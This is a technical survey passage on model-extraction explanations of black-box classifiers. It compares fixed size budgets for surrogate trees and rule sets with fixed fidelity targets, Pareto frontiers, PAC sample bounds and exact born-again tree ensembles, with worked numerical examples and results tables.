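The black box f agrees with itself on every input, and a tree with a separate leaf for every possible input would agree with it too, but neither explains anything to a person. A surrogate therefore has to be readable, and extra fidelity can't make up for losing that. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* bases this requirement on the limits of human cognition and gives the example of a tree with a hundred levels, which hardly anyone would call interpretable. Craven and Shavlik expected that some networks would need very large trees for a close match, so they gave TREPAN a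 size limit.

An incomplete tree can still be useful if its readers can check what they find in it against f. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used a tree of 31 nodes to explain a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. For some patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk otherwise. A physician knew of no medical connection, but suggested that patients with these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who might have done something about their diabetes risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest had the same pattern. None of the features in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most influential, so a ranking of features would have missed it.

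Limiting the size also helps statistically, because the more trees an explainer chooses between, the larger the test sample has to be. Without a limit, there are so many candidate trees that Hoeffding's bound becomes useless. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most 16 leaves, there are no more than about 2 × 10³¹ trees. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of this number, so about 95,000 inputs are enough to measure the fidelity of all these trees at once to within two percentage points. An explainer with that many queries could even fit the tree and score it on the same inputs.

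These are good reasons to have a limit, but none of them yields a value for k.

### TREPAN: spend the budget where the tree is most wrong

TREPAN starts with the network's training examples, replaces their labels with the network's outputs, and puts them all in one leaf. It then turns leaves into tests, one at a time. The next leaf to split is the one with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

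where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that end up in leaf n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where agreement is 90%, and 10% reach another, where agreement is 55%. The products are 0.040 and 0.045, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf. Each product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong in that leaf, and therefore the most that any further tests below it could add to fidelity.

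TREPAN splits the worst leaves found so far first and can therefore stop at any point, which suits a fixed budget. Most tree learners at the time finished one branch before starting the next, so a cap of 15 tests could have left a tree detailed on one side and almost empty on the other.

To find a test for the chosen leaf, TREPAN first looks for the single-feature condition with the highest gain ratio, a standard measure of how well a test separates the classes. It then tries to extend that condition into an "at least m of n" test by adding one condition at a time, each time keeping m the same or raising it by one. For a bank, the search might go from "stable employment" to "both stable employment and high income", and then to "at least two of stable employment, high income and good credit history". An ordinary tree needs five tests to express that last condition, which TREPAN can express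 in one.

TREPAN makes a leaf final when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same class from the network. TREPAN queries the network for more examples until it can determine whether the leaf meets this criterion. The tree stops growing when all its leaves are final or when it has 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, which learned trees from the true labels and had no such cap:

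| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | Internal nodes: TREPAN / C4.5 | Accuracy: TREPAN / C4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 81.8% / 71.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 87.6% / 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 91.4% / 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 90.8% / 89.2% |

The protein-coding row is the best evidence here for fixing the size. C4.5 used 155 tests on average and was still slightly less accurate than a surrogate with ten. Part of the difference in size comes from how tests are counted, since the surrogate's ten tests contained 36 conditions in total, but that is still far fewer than 155.

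The size cap may explain some of the 14 points of fidelity missing from the promoter row, but it can't explain all of them. The ten promoter trees had 92 internal nodes in total, so at most about half of them can have reached 15. The others must have stopped because TREPAN classified every leaf as final. It based that classification partly on generated sequences, whereas fidelity was measured on real ones. This mismatch probably accounts for some of the missing points, and a larger k would not have fixed it.

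Craven and Shavlik give no reason for setting the limit at 15. They did not check whether people could follow a tree with 15 tests, or whether 20 would have been too many. They argue that their trees are comprehensible because the counts of nodes and conditions are mostly similar to those of ordinary learned trees. This argument depends on people being able to read ordinary learned trees.

### Bastani and colleagues: sample inside each leaf

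Bastani and colleagues use tests on a single feature, such as "age ≤ 50", and focus on generating better inputs. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the population as several overlapping clusters, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. The features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters together capture some of the dependence between them. With loan data, one cluster might hold young people with short careers and another older people with long ones, so the model would generate far fewer twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment than TREPAN does.

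To split a leaf, the algorithm needs many inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to it. An earlier method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole population and discards those that land elsewhere, so it runs out of data deep in the tree. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 inputs there takes about a million draws.

Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste by sampling from the leaf directly. The path to a leaf amounts to a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ on each feature i, either of which may be infinite. Cluster j has some weight φⱼ in the population, and its weight inside the leaf is proportional to

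φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the cluster's mean and standard deviation for feature i, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is the share of the cluster that lies within the limits. For example, suppose 70% of applicants belong to a young cluster and 30% to an old one, and the leaf requires an age over 60, which 1% of the young cluster and 60% of the old one satisfy. The weights are then 0.007 and 0.18, so about 96% of the draws come from the old cluster. After picking a cluster, the algorithm draws each feature from its normal distribution, cut off at the limits, and every draw lands in the leaf.

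It then asks f for the class of each input and chooses the test with the largest gain. The gain depends on the impurity of a region C,

H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²),

where the sum is over the classes y. Impurity is zero if f gives everything in the region the same class. The gain of a test is the impurity of the leaf minus the impurities of the two new leaves. Take a leaf that holds 20% of all inputs, half of which f refuses. Its impurity is 0.2 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.1. If a test divides it into two equal parts with 90% and 10% refusals, each part has an impurity of 0.1 × (1 − 0.81 − 0.01) = 0.018, and the gain is 0.064. The algorithm compares the best gain in every leaf and splits the leaf where it is highest.

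This quantity is closely related to the sufficiency score for trees that Dasgupta and colleagues define. H summed over all the leaves is exactly one minus that score, so each split raises the score by its gain. In the example, the score rises by 6.4 points and fidelity by 8. But for the bank whose approvals depend on employment, debt and credit history, testing employment first raises the score without raising fidelity, so a method that chose splits by fidelity alone might not make that split. The algorithm therefore does not quite maximise fidelity at each step. There is some sense in this, though choosing one split at a time has failures of its own.

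Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges to the tree the same procedure would build with unlimited samples, which they call the exact greedy tree. For any margin and any confidence level, with enough samples per split, the two trees agree with that confidence on all but that margin of the inputs. They assume that the input density is continuous and bounded and that no two tests tie for the largest gain.

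The theorem covers only sampling error and does not bound how far the exact greedy tree is from f. With k = 1, the exact greedy tree is a single leaf, so the extracted tree converges to that leaf and explains nothing. The theorem also doesn't give the number of samples needed, which can be large in practice. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared the tests at corresponding nodes. On average, 52% of the nodes matched with 2,000 samples per split and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for the born-again method. Two auditors who ran the better method on the same forest would still get noticeably different trees.

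For fidelity, Bastani and colleagues mostly report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, with f's outputs as the truth. Their comparison with CART, a standard tree learner, includes these classification tasks:

| Data (cases) | Black box | Fidelity, Bastani and colleagues | Fidelity, CART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer (569) | forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
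| Breast cancer (569) | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology (366) | forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology (366) | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Bastani and colleagues' new algorithm is ahead in every row of the table, and also in the regression and control tasks they tried. However, half of the margins in the table are below 0.015, and the largest comes from a dataset of 97 patients, where a single test case can move the score by several points. The table also lists no tree sizes, so it does not show fidelity at a stated size budget. They did plot fidelity against size for the diabetes forest and for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and their trees beat both CART and born-again trees at every size shown.

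The meaning of k shifts within the paper. In the algorithm, a tree of size k has k leaves, because the algorithm starts with one leaf and makes k − 1 splits. In the plots, size is the total number of nodes, and a tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes. The diabetes tree with 31 nodes therefore has 16 leaves and 15 tests, which matches TREPAN's cap from two decades earlier. The cart controller got a tree with 15 nodes, or seven tests. Bastani and colleagues do not argue for either size. Both are the sizes of complete binary trees, of depth four and depth three, which may be the only reason they were chosen.

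### BETA and MUSE: several caps at once

A rule set can become unreadable because it has too many rules or because a few of its rules are too long. BETA, the method of *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, limits the number of rules and their length separately. So does its successor MUSE, a nearly identical method that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) presented two years later in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*.

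Both methods produce two-level decision sets. An outer condition picks out a group of people, which MUSE calls a subspace, and inner rules describe how f classifies the people in it. In BETA's example, the black box is a neural network that diagnoses depression. One outer condition is "under 50 and male". An inner rule for this group predicts depression if the patient has had depression before and reports insomnia, melancholy and tiredness. If no rule applies to a patient, a default assigns the class that f most often gives to patients no rule covers. If several rules apply, the decision set uses the one that agrees with f most often.

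The learner picks its rules from a list of candidate conditions, each of which holds for at least 1% of the data. It looks for the set with the highest weighted sum of five scores. The first rewards agreement with f, and the second rewards covering many inputs with at least one rule. The remaining three penalise overlap between rules, the use of the same feature in an outer condition and its inner rules, and the total number of conditions. On top of this there are three hard caps:

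- the number of rules,
- the width, meaning the number of conditions in any one outer condition or inner rule, and
- the number of subspaces.

Size is both capped and penalised, so the learner may trade some fidelity for fewer conditions even when the surrogate is well below the caps. How much fidelity it trades depends on the weights. The problem is therefore not purely one of maximising fidelity within a budget.

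Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so both methods use a local search that adds, removes and swaps rules. The search is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible total, but this doesn't rule out a useless result. To keep every score positive, the methods subtract each penalty from a very large upper bound, so an explanation with no rules scores very high because it incurs no penalties. With 100 candidate conditions for each level and equal weights, this empty explanation reaches more than 99.99% of the best total. The case for these methods therefore has to rest on their experiments.

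Lakkaraju and colleagues set MUSE's caps at 20 rules, a width of seven and five subspaces. They say the right values depend on the application and leave them to the user, as the BETA paper does, but they give no reason for their own. They did tune the five weights, lowering each from 100 until, on a validation sample, the rules covered too few cases, overlapped too often or, apparently, agreed with the network less than 85% of the time. This comes close to a fidelity requirement, but the procedure doesn't raise the caps if no rule set within them reaches 85%.

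The caps are also generous. An explanation that prints each outer condition only once could contain 5 × 7 + 20 × 7 = 175 conditions and still be within the limits. The example of the hundred-level tree shows that some trees are too big to read, but it doesn't show whether 175 conditions are too many. The user studies by Bastani and colleagues and by Lakkaraju and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation and did not vary the limit.

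On the depression data, from about 33,000 people, MUSE reached about 80% fidelity to a five-layer network with an average of ten conditions per rule. The average can exceed seven because a rule counts both its outer and inner conditions. The competing rule learners needed at least 20 conditions per rule for the same fidelity. The BETA paper gives about 85% for what looks like the same experiment, since the data, network depth and user-study results match. Neither paper explains the difference. They also don't report how often the network predicted depression, so it is hard to judge how far either figure exceeds the fidelity of a surrogate that calls everyone healthy.

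MUSE addresses the complaint that a small explanation leaves things out by letting users choose which features it focuses on. A doctor who wants to know how the network treats smokers and people who don't exercise can ask for an explanation whose outer conditions use only those two features. The size budget stays the same, but it is used for the doctor's question. Restricting the outer conditions can't raise the best attainable total and may lower it, but it lets a reader get through several short explanations when one long one would be too much. In a test with randomly chosen features of interest, MUSE needed about 22% fewer rules than one competitor and 38% fewer than another at the same fidelity. Both competitors had to handle each subspace separately, while MUSE chose the subspaces and the rules together.

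### Limits in work from 2026

The black boxes in these experiments were small by present standards. TREPAN's networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and the forests and networks of 2017 and 2019 were trained on tables with at most a few hundred features. The fidelity figures are now of historical interest, but researchers still fix size limits in advance, and two papers from 2026 have changed what happens when the limit is too tight.

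Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, include a size limit in their definition of an explanation. A readable model explains f on some region of inputs if its error there is within ε of the lowest error that any model in its class achieves, and its complexity is at most a threshold κ. The first condition compares the model even with those above the threshold, so the definition is stricter than the constrained problem, and sometimes no model satisfies it.

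In the bank example, the best tree of any size equals f and has five leaves, while the best tree with four leaves disagrees with f on 12.5% of applicants. With ε at 10% and κ at four leaves, the bank's classifier has no explanation under the definition, whereas the constrained problem with k = 4 would return the four-leaf tree, with a fidelity of 87.5%. But the definition can also be too lenient, because it measures error relative to the best model in the class. If the class contains only trees with a single test, the best of them disagrees with f on 25% of applicants, and so does "refuse everyone". "Refuse everyone" then counts as an explanation for any ε, with a fidelity of 75%.

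In their experiments, Fossemò and colleagues do something closer to the older methods. Each black box is a neural network that predicts which of two recipes a particular person prefers, or that the preference is uncertain. The surrogate is a short list of rules that add to or subtract from a recipe's cost, for example a penalty for stewed dishes, and it predicts that the person prefers the recipe with the lower cost. They tried limits of one to five rules. Over that range, fidelity rose by about 11 to 13%, precision and recall mostly fell a little, and running time grew exponentially. They concluded that four rules gave the best balance between performance and time, but then used five because they were interested in complex theories. They do explain their choice, but they didn't base it on how much a reader can take in.

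Overall fidelity was about 70%. About 17% of the pairs in the survey data are uncertain, so a constant answer would presumably match the network on a little over 40%, and the rules clearly capture some of the network's behaviour. The five-rule cap is not the only obstacle to higher fidelity, since the surrogates averaged fewer than two rules in one variant, which compressed the recipes' features before learning.

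Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) object in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* that global surrogates, such as the trees of Bastani and colleagues, may contradict outputs of f that the explainer has already seen. Their own surrogate has to match f on every recorded input. It consists of boxes, which are rules that set a lower and an upper limit on a few features. Each rule uses at most k features, chosen because they have the highest positive LIME scores for the input in question, and k starts at three. If two recorded inputs have the same values on the chosen features but different classes, no box can separate them, so the algorithm raises k by one and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored inputs.

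They tried this on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes. After 4,177 inputs the surrogate had 20 boxes, and k was still three. Only 187 inputs (4.5%) had required a change to the boxes on arrival. This is very compact for a surrogate with no recorded errors, but applying it still requires f, because the user has to run LIME to find out which features matter for a new shellfish, and LIME queries the network thousands of times. That k stayed at three is also unsurprising, because the rule for raising it requires exact ties on all the chosen features, and ties are rare among physical measurements. Conflicts short of a tie add boxes instead, and Müller and colleagues set no limit on the number of boxes.

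### What comes back when k is too small

TREPAN, BETA, MUSE and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues have no such provision and return a surrogate even if the budget is too small for f. TREPAN stops at the fifteenth node and outputs the tree it has built, whatever its fidelity. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm stops after at most k − 1 splits. BETA and MUSE assign a default class to any input that no rule covers, so even a nearly empty rule set classifies every input.

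With a budget of three leaves for the bank, the best possible fidelity is 75%. One tree that achieves it tests employment, then debt, and has "refuse" in all three leaves. The identical leaves make that tree look odd, but a 16-leaf surrogate for a larger classifier would usually look sensible, with familiar features near the top and a mixture of classes at the bottom. A tree with 15 tests is the same size at 70% fidelity as at 95%, so readers can't tell how faithful it is unless the explainer measures and reports the fidelity and they notice the figure.

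A reader can't tell from a low fidelity score alone whether k is too small. The sampling may have been poor, as it probably was for TREPAN's promoter trees. The search may also have missed a better tree of the same size, or the explanation language may lack the right kind of test. The simplest check is to raise k and see whether fidelity improves, but then the size is no longer fixed.

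## Fix the fidelity or show the trade-off, and let the size follow

An explainer who raises k to see whether fidelity improves has already half given up the size budget. The opposite view gives it up entirely. It fixes the disagreement ε that the explanation's use can bear, and then looks for the smallest surrogate that stays within it:

minimise size(g) subject to Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

with x drawn from D and g from the explanation language.

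The main argument for fixing fidelity before size is that the explainer cannot choose how large a surrogate f needs. Suppose a tree with six leaves matches one lender's classifier on 95% of applicants, while a second lender's classifier needs a tree with 400 leaves for the same fidelity. Under a cap of 16 leaves, both lenders publish trees that look much alike. With ε fixed at 5%, the first publishes a tree with six leaves and the second a tree with 400, so a regulator can see that the second lender's decisions follow no short set of tests.

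ε is also easier to argue about than k. For a lender with 50,000 applications a year, an ε of 2% means the surrogate may give the wrong decision for up to 1,000 people. The difference between 16 leaves and 20 has no comparably concrete meaning.

Still, the size f needs is defined only once D, ε and the explanation language are fixed. A surrogate for the bank whose approvals depend on employment, debt and credit history needs five leaves as an ordinary tree, but three if the tree can test whether two features are equal. Most tree learners choose one split at a time and can miss the smallest tree, so the size they find is an upper bound, and the second lender's classifier may need fewer than 400 leaves.

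### Raising the budget until the surrogate passes

The plainest way to solve the problem uses the fixed-size methods as a subroutine:

1. Choose D, ε and the largest size K worth trying.
2. Fit the most faithful surrogate you can with a small budget, say two leaves.
3. Measure its disagreement with f on fresh inputs from D.
4. If the disagreement is within ε, allowing for sampling error, stop and report the size. If not, double the budget and fit again.
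5. If the surrogate of size K also fails, report the failure and the fidelity it reached.

Doubling the number of leaves from two to 1,024 takes ten fits. If the tree with 64 leaves passes and the one with 32 does not, the explainer can try sizes in between. A failure at 1,024 leaves means this learner found no tree within ε up to that size. Proving that no such tree exists is much harder.

Step 4 can wrongly accept a tree much more often than the error rate of a single test suggests, because it tests several trees and stops at the first one that passes. Suppose that all ten trees disagree with f slightly more than ε allows, and that each test has a 5% chance of passing such a tree by luck. If each test uses a separate sample, the chance that the procedure accepts one of these trees is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

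One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests, so that each of the ten has only a 0.5% chance of a false pass. Suppose ε is 5% and a tree passes only if its measured disagreement is 3% or less, a margin of two points. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, a single test then needs about 3,700 inputs, and each of ten tests needs about 6,600. All ten can share one sample as long as nothing learned from it influences the fitting. If the explainer adds the test inputs that the tree got wrong to the training set, any further tests need a new sample.

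The other remedy is to search however one likes and keep a final sample unused until the search is over. This sample is for a single test of one surrogate, so 3,700 inputs are enough. If the surrogate fails, the explainer has to report that, or draw a new sample and count the second attempt as another test. An outsider can check this procedure more easily than a correction for ten tests. With either remedy, the margin makes the reported size somewhat larger than necessary, because a tree whose true disagreement is 4% will usually fail.

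### A size penalty moves the choice elsewhere

Many methods fix neither quantity. They maximise fidelity minus a penalty for each leaf, which makes it look as if the data had chosen the size. Take four invented surrogates of the same classifier:

| Leaves | Fidelity | Score with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf | Score with a penalty of 0.002 per leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
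| 7 | 0.88 | **0.810** | 0.866 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.780 | **0.900** |
| 31 | 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.888 |

The higher penalty gives seven leaves and the lower one gives 15. Any penalty between 0.00625 and 0.02 gives seven, and any between 0.00125 and 0.00625 gives 15, so whoever sets the penalty also sets the size. A cap of ten leaves would also give seven, but readers can at least tell what a cap means, whereas few people have a view on whether a leaf should be worth a fifth of a point of fidelity or a whole point.

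A penalty can also make a good surrogate impossible to select. A tree with 11 leaves and a fidelity of 0.90 would beat the seven-leaf tree only if the penalty were below 0.005, and the 15-leaf tree only if it were above 0.0075. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the 11-leaf tree is never chosen, although it is the best choice for anyone who can manage at most 12 leaves.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes the same substitution in sparse regression, where some researchers cap the number of active features and others charge for each one. For random forests, which classify by the combined votes of many trees, Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, use a more elaborate penalty. They filter the forest's branches down to a smaller set of rules and tune the filters to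 maximise

w × fidelity + (1 − w) / (1 + exp(5 × (L/(mn) − 1))),

where L is the number of conditions in the rules, m the number of classes, n the number of features, and w a weight between 0 and 1. With two classes and ten features, mn is 20. The fraction multiplied by 1 − w is then 0.92 for ten conditions, 0.5 for 20 and 0.007 for 40. At equal weights, an explanation that grows from ten conditions to 20 has to gain 42 points of fidelity to keep its score, but one that grows from 40 to 80 has to gain less than one. The formula therefore contains a soft cap at about mn conditions and charges next to nothing for size beyond it. Zhang and colleagues justify its shape by the intuition that the score should fall steeply when an explanation is too large, which leaves open why "too large" should mean mn.

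### Computing the whole frontier

If any single penalty is hard to defend, the explainer can compute the entire fidelity–size frontier and let the user choose from it. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, do something similar for decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches may rejoin. Their frontier sets fidelity against an explainability score rather than size alone. The score rewards diagrams for being small and for using features the user prefers to see.

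They turn the search into a weighted maximum satisfiability problem. A solver looks for an assignment of true and false to the variables that satisfies every hard logical clause and maximises the total weight of the soft clauses satisfied. The variables describe which test sits at each node and where each branch leads. The hard clauses ensure that the diagram is well formed and trace every sampled input through it to a class. Each sampled input also has a soft clause that holds if the diagram agrees with f on that input, and further soft clauses add weight for leaving nodes unused and for using preferred features.

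Each call to the solver gives one point on the frontier. Suppose the first is a diagram with a fidelity of 90% and an explainability score of 0.89. No diagram can beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other, and diagrams that are worse on both are not on the frontier. Any other frontier point must therefore have either higher fidelity and a lower score, or lower fidelity and a higher score. The algorithm searches each of these two regions by calling the solver again with limits on the score, and continues until no region is left. It also finds points that no fixed penalty would select, such as the surrogate with 11 leaves.

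One of the black boxes is a monitor for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The monitor uses the clouds, the time of day and the starting position to determine whether the camera system's estimate of the distance to the runway's centreline can be trusted. Torfah and colleagues show three of the diagrams they found for it, with fidelities of 61%, 90% and 94% and explainability scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.71. The 90% diagram classifies the estimate as trustworthy in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any hour if it starts within half a metre. A user given only the most faithful diagram would not have learned that a much simpler one was only four percentage points less faithful.

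They ran the algorithm on two neural networks as well, with at most seven nodes per diagram:

| Black box | Features | Sampled inputs | Frontier points | Median solver call | Longest solver call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem-prover predictor | 6 | 338 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Runway monitor | 3 | 333 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
| Loan predictor | 4 | 365 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |

The algorithm is guaranteed to return every combination of fidelity and score on the frontier, but only for the sampled inputs, the given features and at most seven nodes. The seven-node limit is still a size budget, so if a classifier needs a surrogate with 20 nodes at the chosen ε, the search will not find that surrogate.

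The sample is a less certain guide to other inputs. Torfah and colleagues chose the sample sizes with a formula that assumes one of the permitted diagrams equals f exactly. Without that assumption, their more general formula would require about 14,000 inputs for the runway monitor, some forty times as many, and the solver's problem would grow in proportion. The frontier also seems sensitive to the sample. When they tightened the error margin from 5% to 3%, which took 555 to 703 inputs, the number of frontier points fell from 4, 7 and 7 to 3, 5 and 4. A larger sample allows finer differences in fidelity, which should if anything produce more points, so some of the original ones may have appeared by chance. A finished frontier is easy to check without a solver, since about 7,000 fresh inputs are enough to measure the fidelity of seven diagrams to within two points each.

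The longest call in the tighter runs took almost 22 minutes, for a loan predictor with four features. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, therefore settle for a weaker guarantee in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. Their program spends half its time on a randomised search, which grows trees one node at a time and keeps the best combinations of fidelity and explainability found so far. In the other half, a solver takes each of these trees and looks for a slightly better one nearby. If it finds one, that tree replaces the original and the check starts again. If none exists, the tree counts as locally optimal.

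"Nearby" means within about two points of fidelity and five points of explainability. In three of their four main benchmarks, all features have equal weight, so removing a test raises the explainability score by one, and five points cover every permitted size. The certificate for a tree with 80% fidelity then rules out a tree of the same size with 81% fidelity, but not one with 90%.

Joshi and colleagues compared their program with the 2021 tool, limiting both to trees with at most five tests and giving each 20 minutes. The 2021 tool finished on the runway monitor and on a small network trained on data about a balance scale. On those two, the randomised search alone found eight of the 12 frontier points. For networks trained on car-evaluation data (six features) and yeast data (eight features), the 2021 tool returned nothing in the time allowed. Their program returned at least four trees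 for each, and certified two of them.

That is a real gain in reach, but the trees are still tiny and the statistical guarantee is weak. The sample sizes guarantee fidelity only to within 25 points, with 90% confidence, so a measured 92% could in principle be 67%. That margin is a worst case over all permitted trees, and testing the finished trees on fresh inputs would give much tighter figures. Neither program is practical for surrogates of 50 or 500 leaves, so the explainer has to return to raising the budget step by step and plotting the results.

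### Guarantees that depend on the number of possible trees

Suppose the explainer wants to fit a tree and certify it on the same inputs. A tree whose true disagreement with f exceeds ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm) of matching f on all of m random inputs. If the learner chooses from a set H of possible trees, the chance that any bad tree gets through is at most |H| × exp(−εm). Setting this equal to a permitted failure rate δ gives

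m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With at least m inputs, the probability is at least 1 − δ that any tree in H that matches f on all of them has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

A larger size budget needs more queries because it allows more trees. With 20 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 5%, the bound is about 330 inputs for trees with at most four leaves and 1,500 for trees with at most 16.

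A surrogate rarely matches f on every input, so Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extend the bound to trees that make a few errors on the sample. For a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence, they calculate these sample sizes:

| Tests in the tree | No errors allowed | Up to 5 errors | Up to 15 errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
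| 3 | 124 | 204 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 546 |

Their program, TREPAC, splits leaves until the errors fall to the permitted number or the tree reaches its size limit. If the tree reaches the limit first, the guarantee does not apply. Unlike TREPAN, TREPAC can detect that its size budget was too small.

Ozaki and colleagues tried it on four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a missing word. Each query was a sentence that gave a person's occupation, period of birth and place of birth but left out the pronoun, and the "class" was whether the model predicted "she" or "he". The trees split mostly on occupation. Half of the common rules extracted predicted "she" for nurses, and most of the others predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers. Matching all four models on the whole sample took 18 tests, and getting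 down to five errors took at least ten. At a given size, trees for the two RoBERTa models made more errors than trees for the two BERT models. Ozaki and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, may be the more complex model and need more nodes. People who fix the fidelity hope to make this kind of comparison.

The case study is less convincing as a test of the guarantee. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 possible sentences. The explainer could have queried each model on all of them and measured the fidelity exactly, with fewer queries than several of the samples in the table. Ozaki and colleagues also take the number of trees with n tests on 22 features to be n²², which overstates the number of small trees but understates the number with 18 tests. Counting the possible shapes, tests and leaf labels gives about 4 × 10³⁸ trees instead of 4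 × 10²⁷, which would raise the required sample from 321 sentences to about 455. Many of those trees agree with one another on every sentence, so the true requirement is somewhat lower.

The explainer can get the same assurance with fewer inputs by testing the finished tree on fresh ones. ln|H| then drops out of the bound, because only one tree is being tested. If the tree makes no errors on 12 fresh inputs, the explainer can claim 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. For 95% fidelity with 95% confidence, 60 such inputs are enough, compared with 1,500 under the bound over all trees of up to 16 leaves. The bound over all trees is useful mainly when queries are limited and the same inputs must be used for both fitting and testing. It also covers every smaller size budget, so the explainer can try one size after another without a further correction.

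### Exact copies of tree ensembles

At ε = 0 the surrogate has to equal f. This can't usually be achieved with query access alone, but some black boxes are opaque only because of their size. For example, the owner of an ensemble of 100 decision trees can read every tree and still not understand the classifier they form together.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) gave the first exact algorithm for turning a tree ensemble into a single tree that agrees with it on every possible input and has the fewest leaves, or the least depth, of any such tree. The algorithm shares a name with the older sampling method that Bastani and colleagues used for comparison, but it does not use sampling. The ensemble's thresholds divide the feature space into small boxes, and its output is constant within each box. If the output is constant across a region, the smallest tree for that region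 is a single leaf. Otherwise, the smallest tree consists of the best first test and the smallest trees for the two regions that test creates. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, solving each region once and reusing the answer.

The number of regions makes the problem difficult. With nine thresholds on each feature, there are 55 ranges per feature, so there are about 500 million regions for five features and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for ten. Vidal and Schiffer skip many regions by bounding how good the trees for them could be, and they found optimal trees for many datasets of practical interest. But *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) points out that the running time still grows exponentially with the number of features. For larger problems, Vidal and Schiffer offer a heuristic that still produces an exact copy, but not always the smallest one.

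They also observed that many of their trees' leaves covered regions that did not help classify real cases. Pruning those leaves made the trees much simpler, apparently without harming their predictions. The pruned tree is no longer an exact copy everywhere, so the reduction in size comes from changing D. A copy that has to match f on all conceivable inputs needs extra leaves for inputs that no real applicant will have.

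*TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) requires agreement only on a supplied dataset from the start, which reduces computation. The method produces rules for one class and assigns every case that satisfies no rule to the other. It first treats the path to each node of each tree as a candidate rule. It accepts a candidate if the ensemble assigns nearly all the cases that satisfy it to the chosen class. If the ensemble assigns none of them to that class, the method discards the candidate, because adding conditions can only remove cases. The remaining candidates are too broad, so the method combines them with paths from a second tree, then a third, until the rules cover every case the ensemble assigns to the chosen class. Finally, it drops redundant rules.

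For an ensemble of 20 trees that predicts whether defendants re-offend, an exact copy on the data took 19 rules and 50 seconds. When Lal and colleagues allowed up to 5% of the cases under a rule to be wrong, six rules reached 98.1% in a fifth of a second. The last 1.9 points of fidelity therefore cost 13 rules. With the same allowance and ensembles of shallow trees, they got these results:

| Data | 10 trees | 20 trees | 50 trees |
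| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 5 rules, 100% | 16 rules, 99.2% | 37 rules, 97.6% |
| Bank marketing | 5 rules, 99.9% | 25 rules, 99.9% | 62 rules, 99.1% |
| Re-offending | 7 rules, 98.8% | 7 rules, 98.0% | 14 rules, 94.3% |
| Breast cancer | 3 rules, 99.6% | 5 rules, 99.6% | 11 rules, 100% |

A cap of 20 rules, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set for MUSE, would fit nine of these 12 ensembles but exclude the three that most need a warning. The size also depends on more than the number of trees. Going from ten trees to 20 left the rule count at seven for the re-offending data but raised it from five to 25 for the bank-marketing data. With slightly deeper trees, an ensemble of 50 for the bank-marketing data took 218 rules and still reached only 98.6%.

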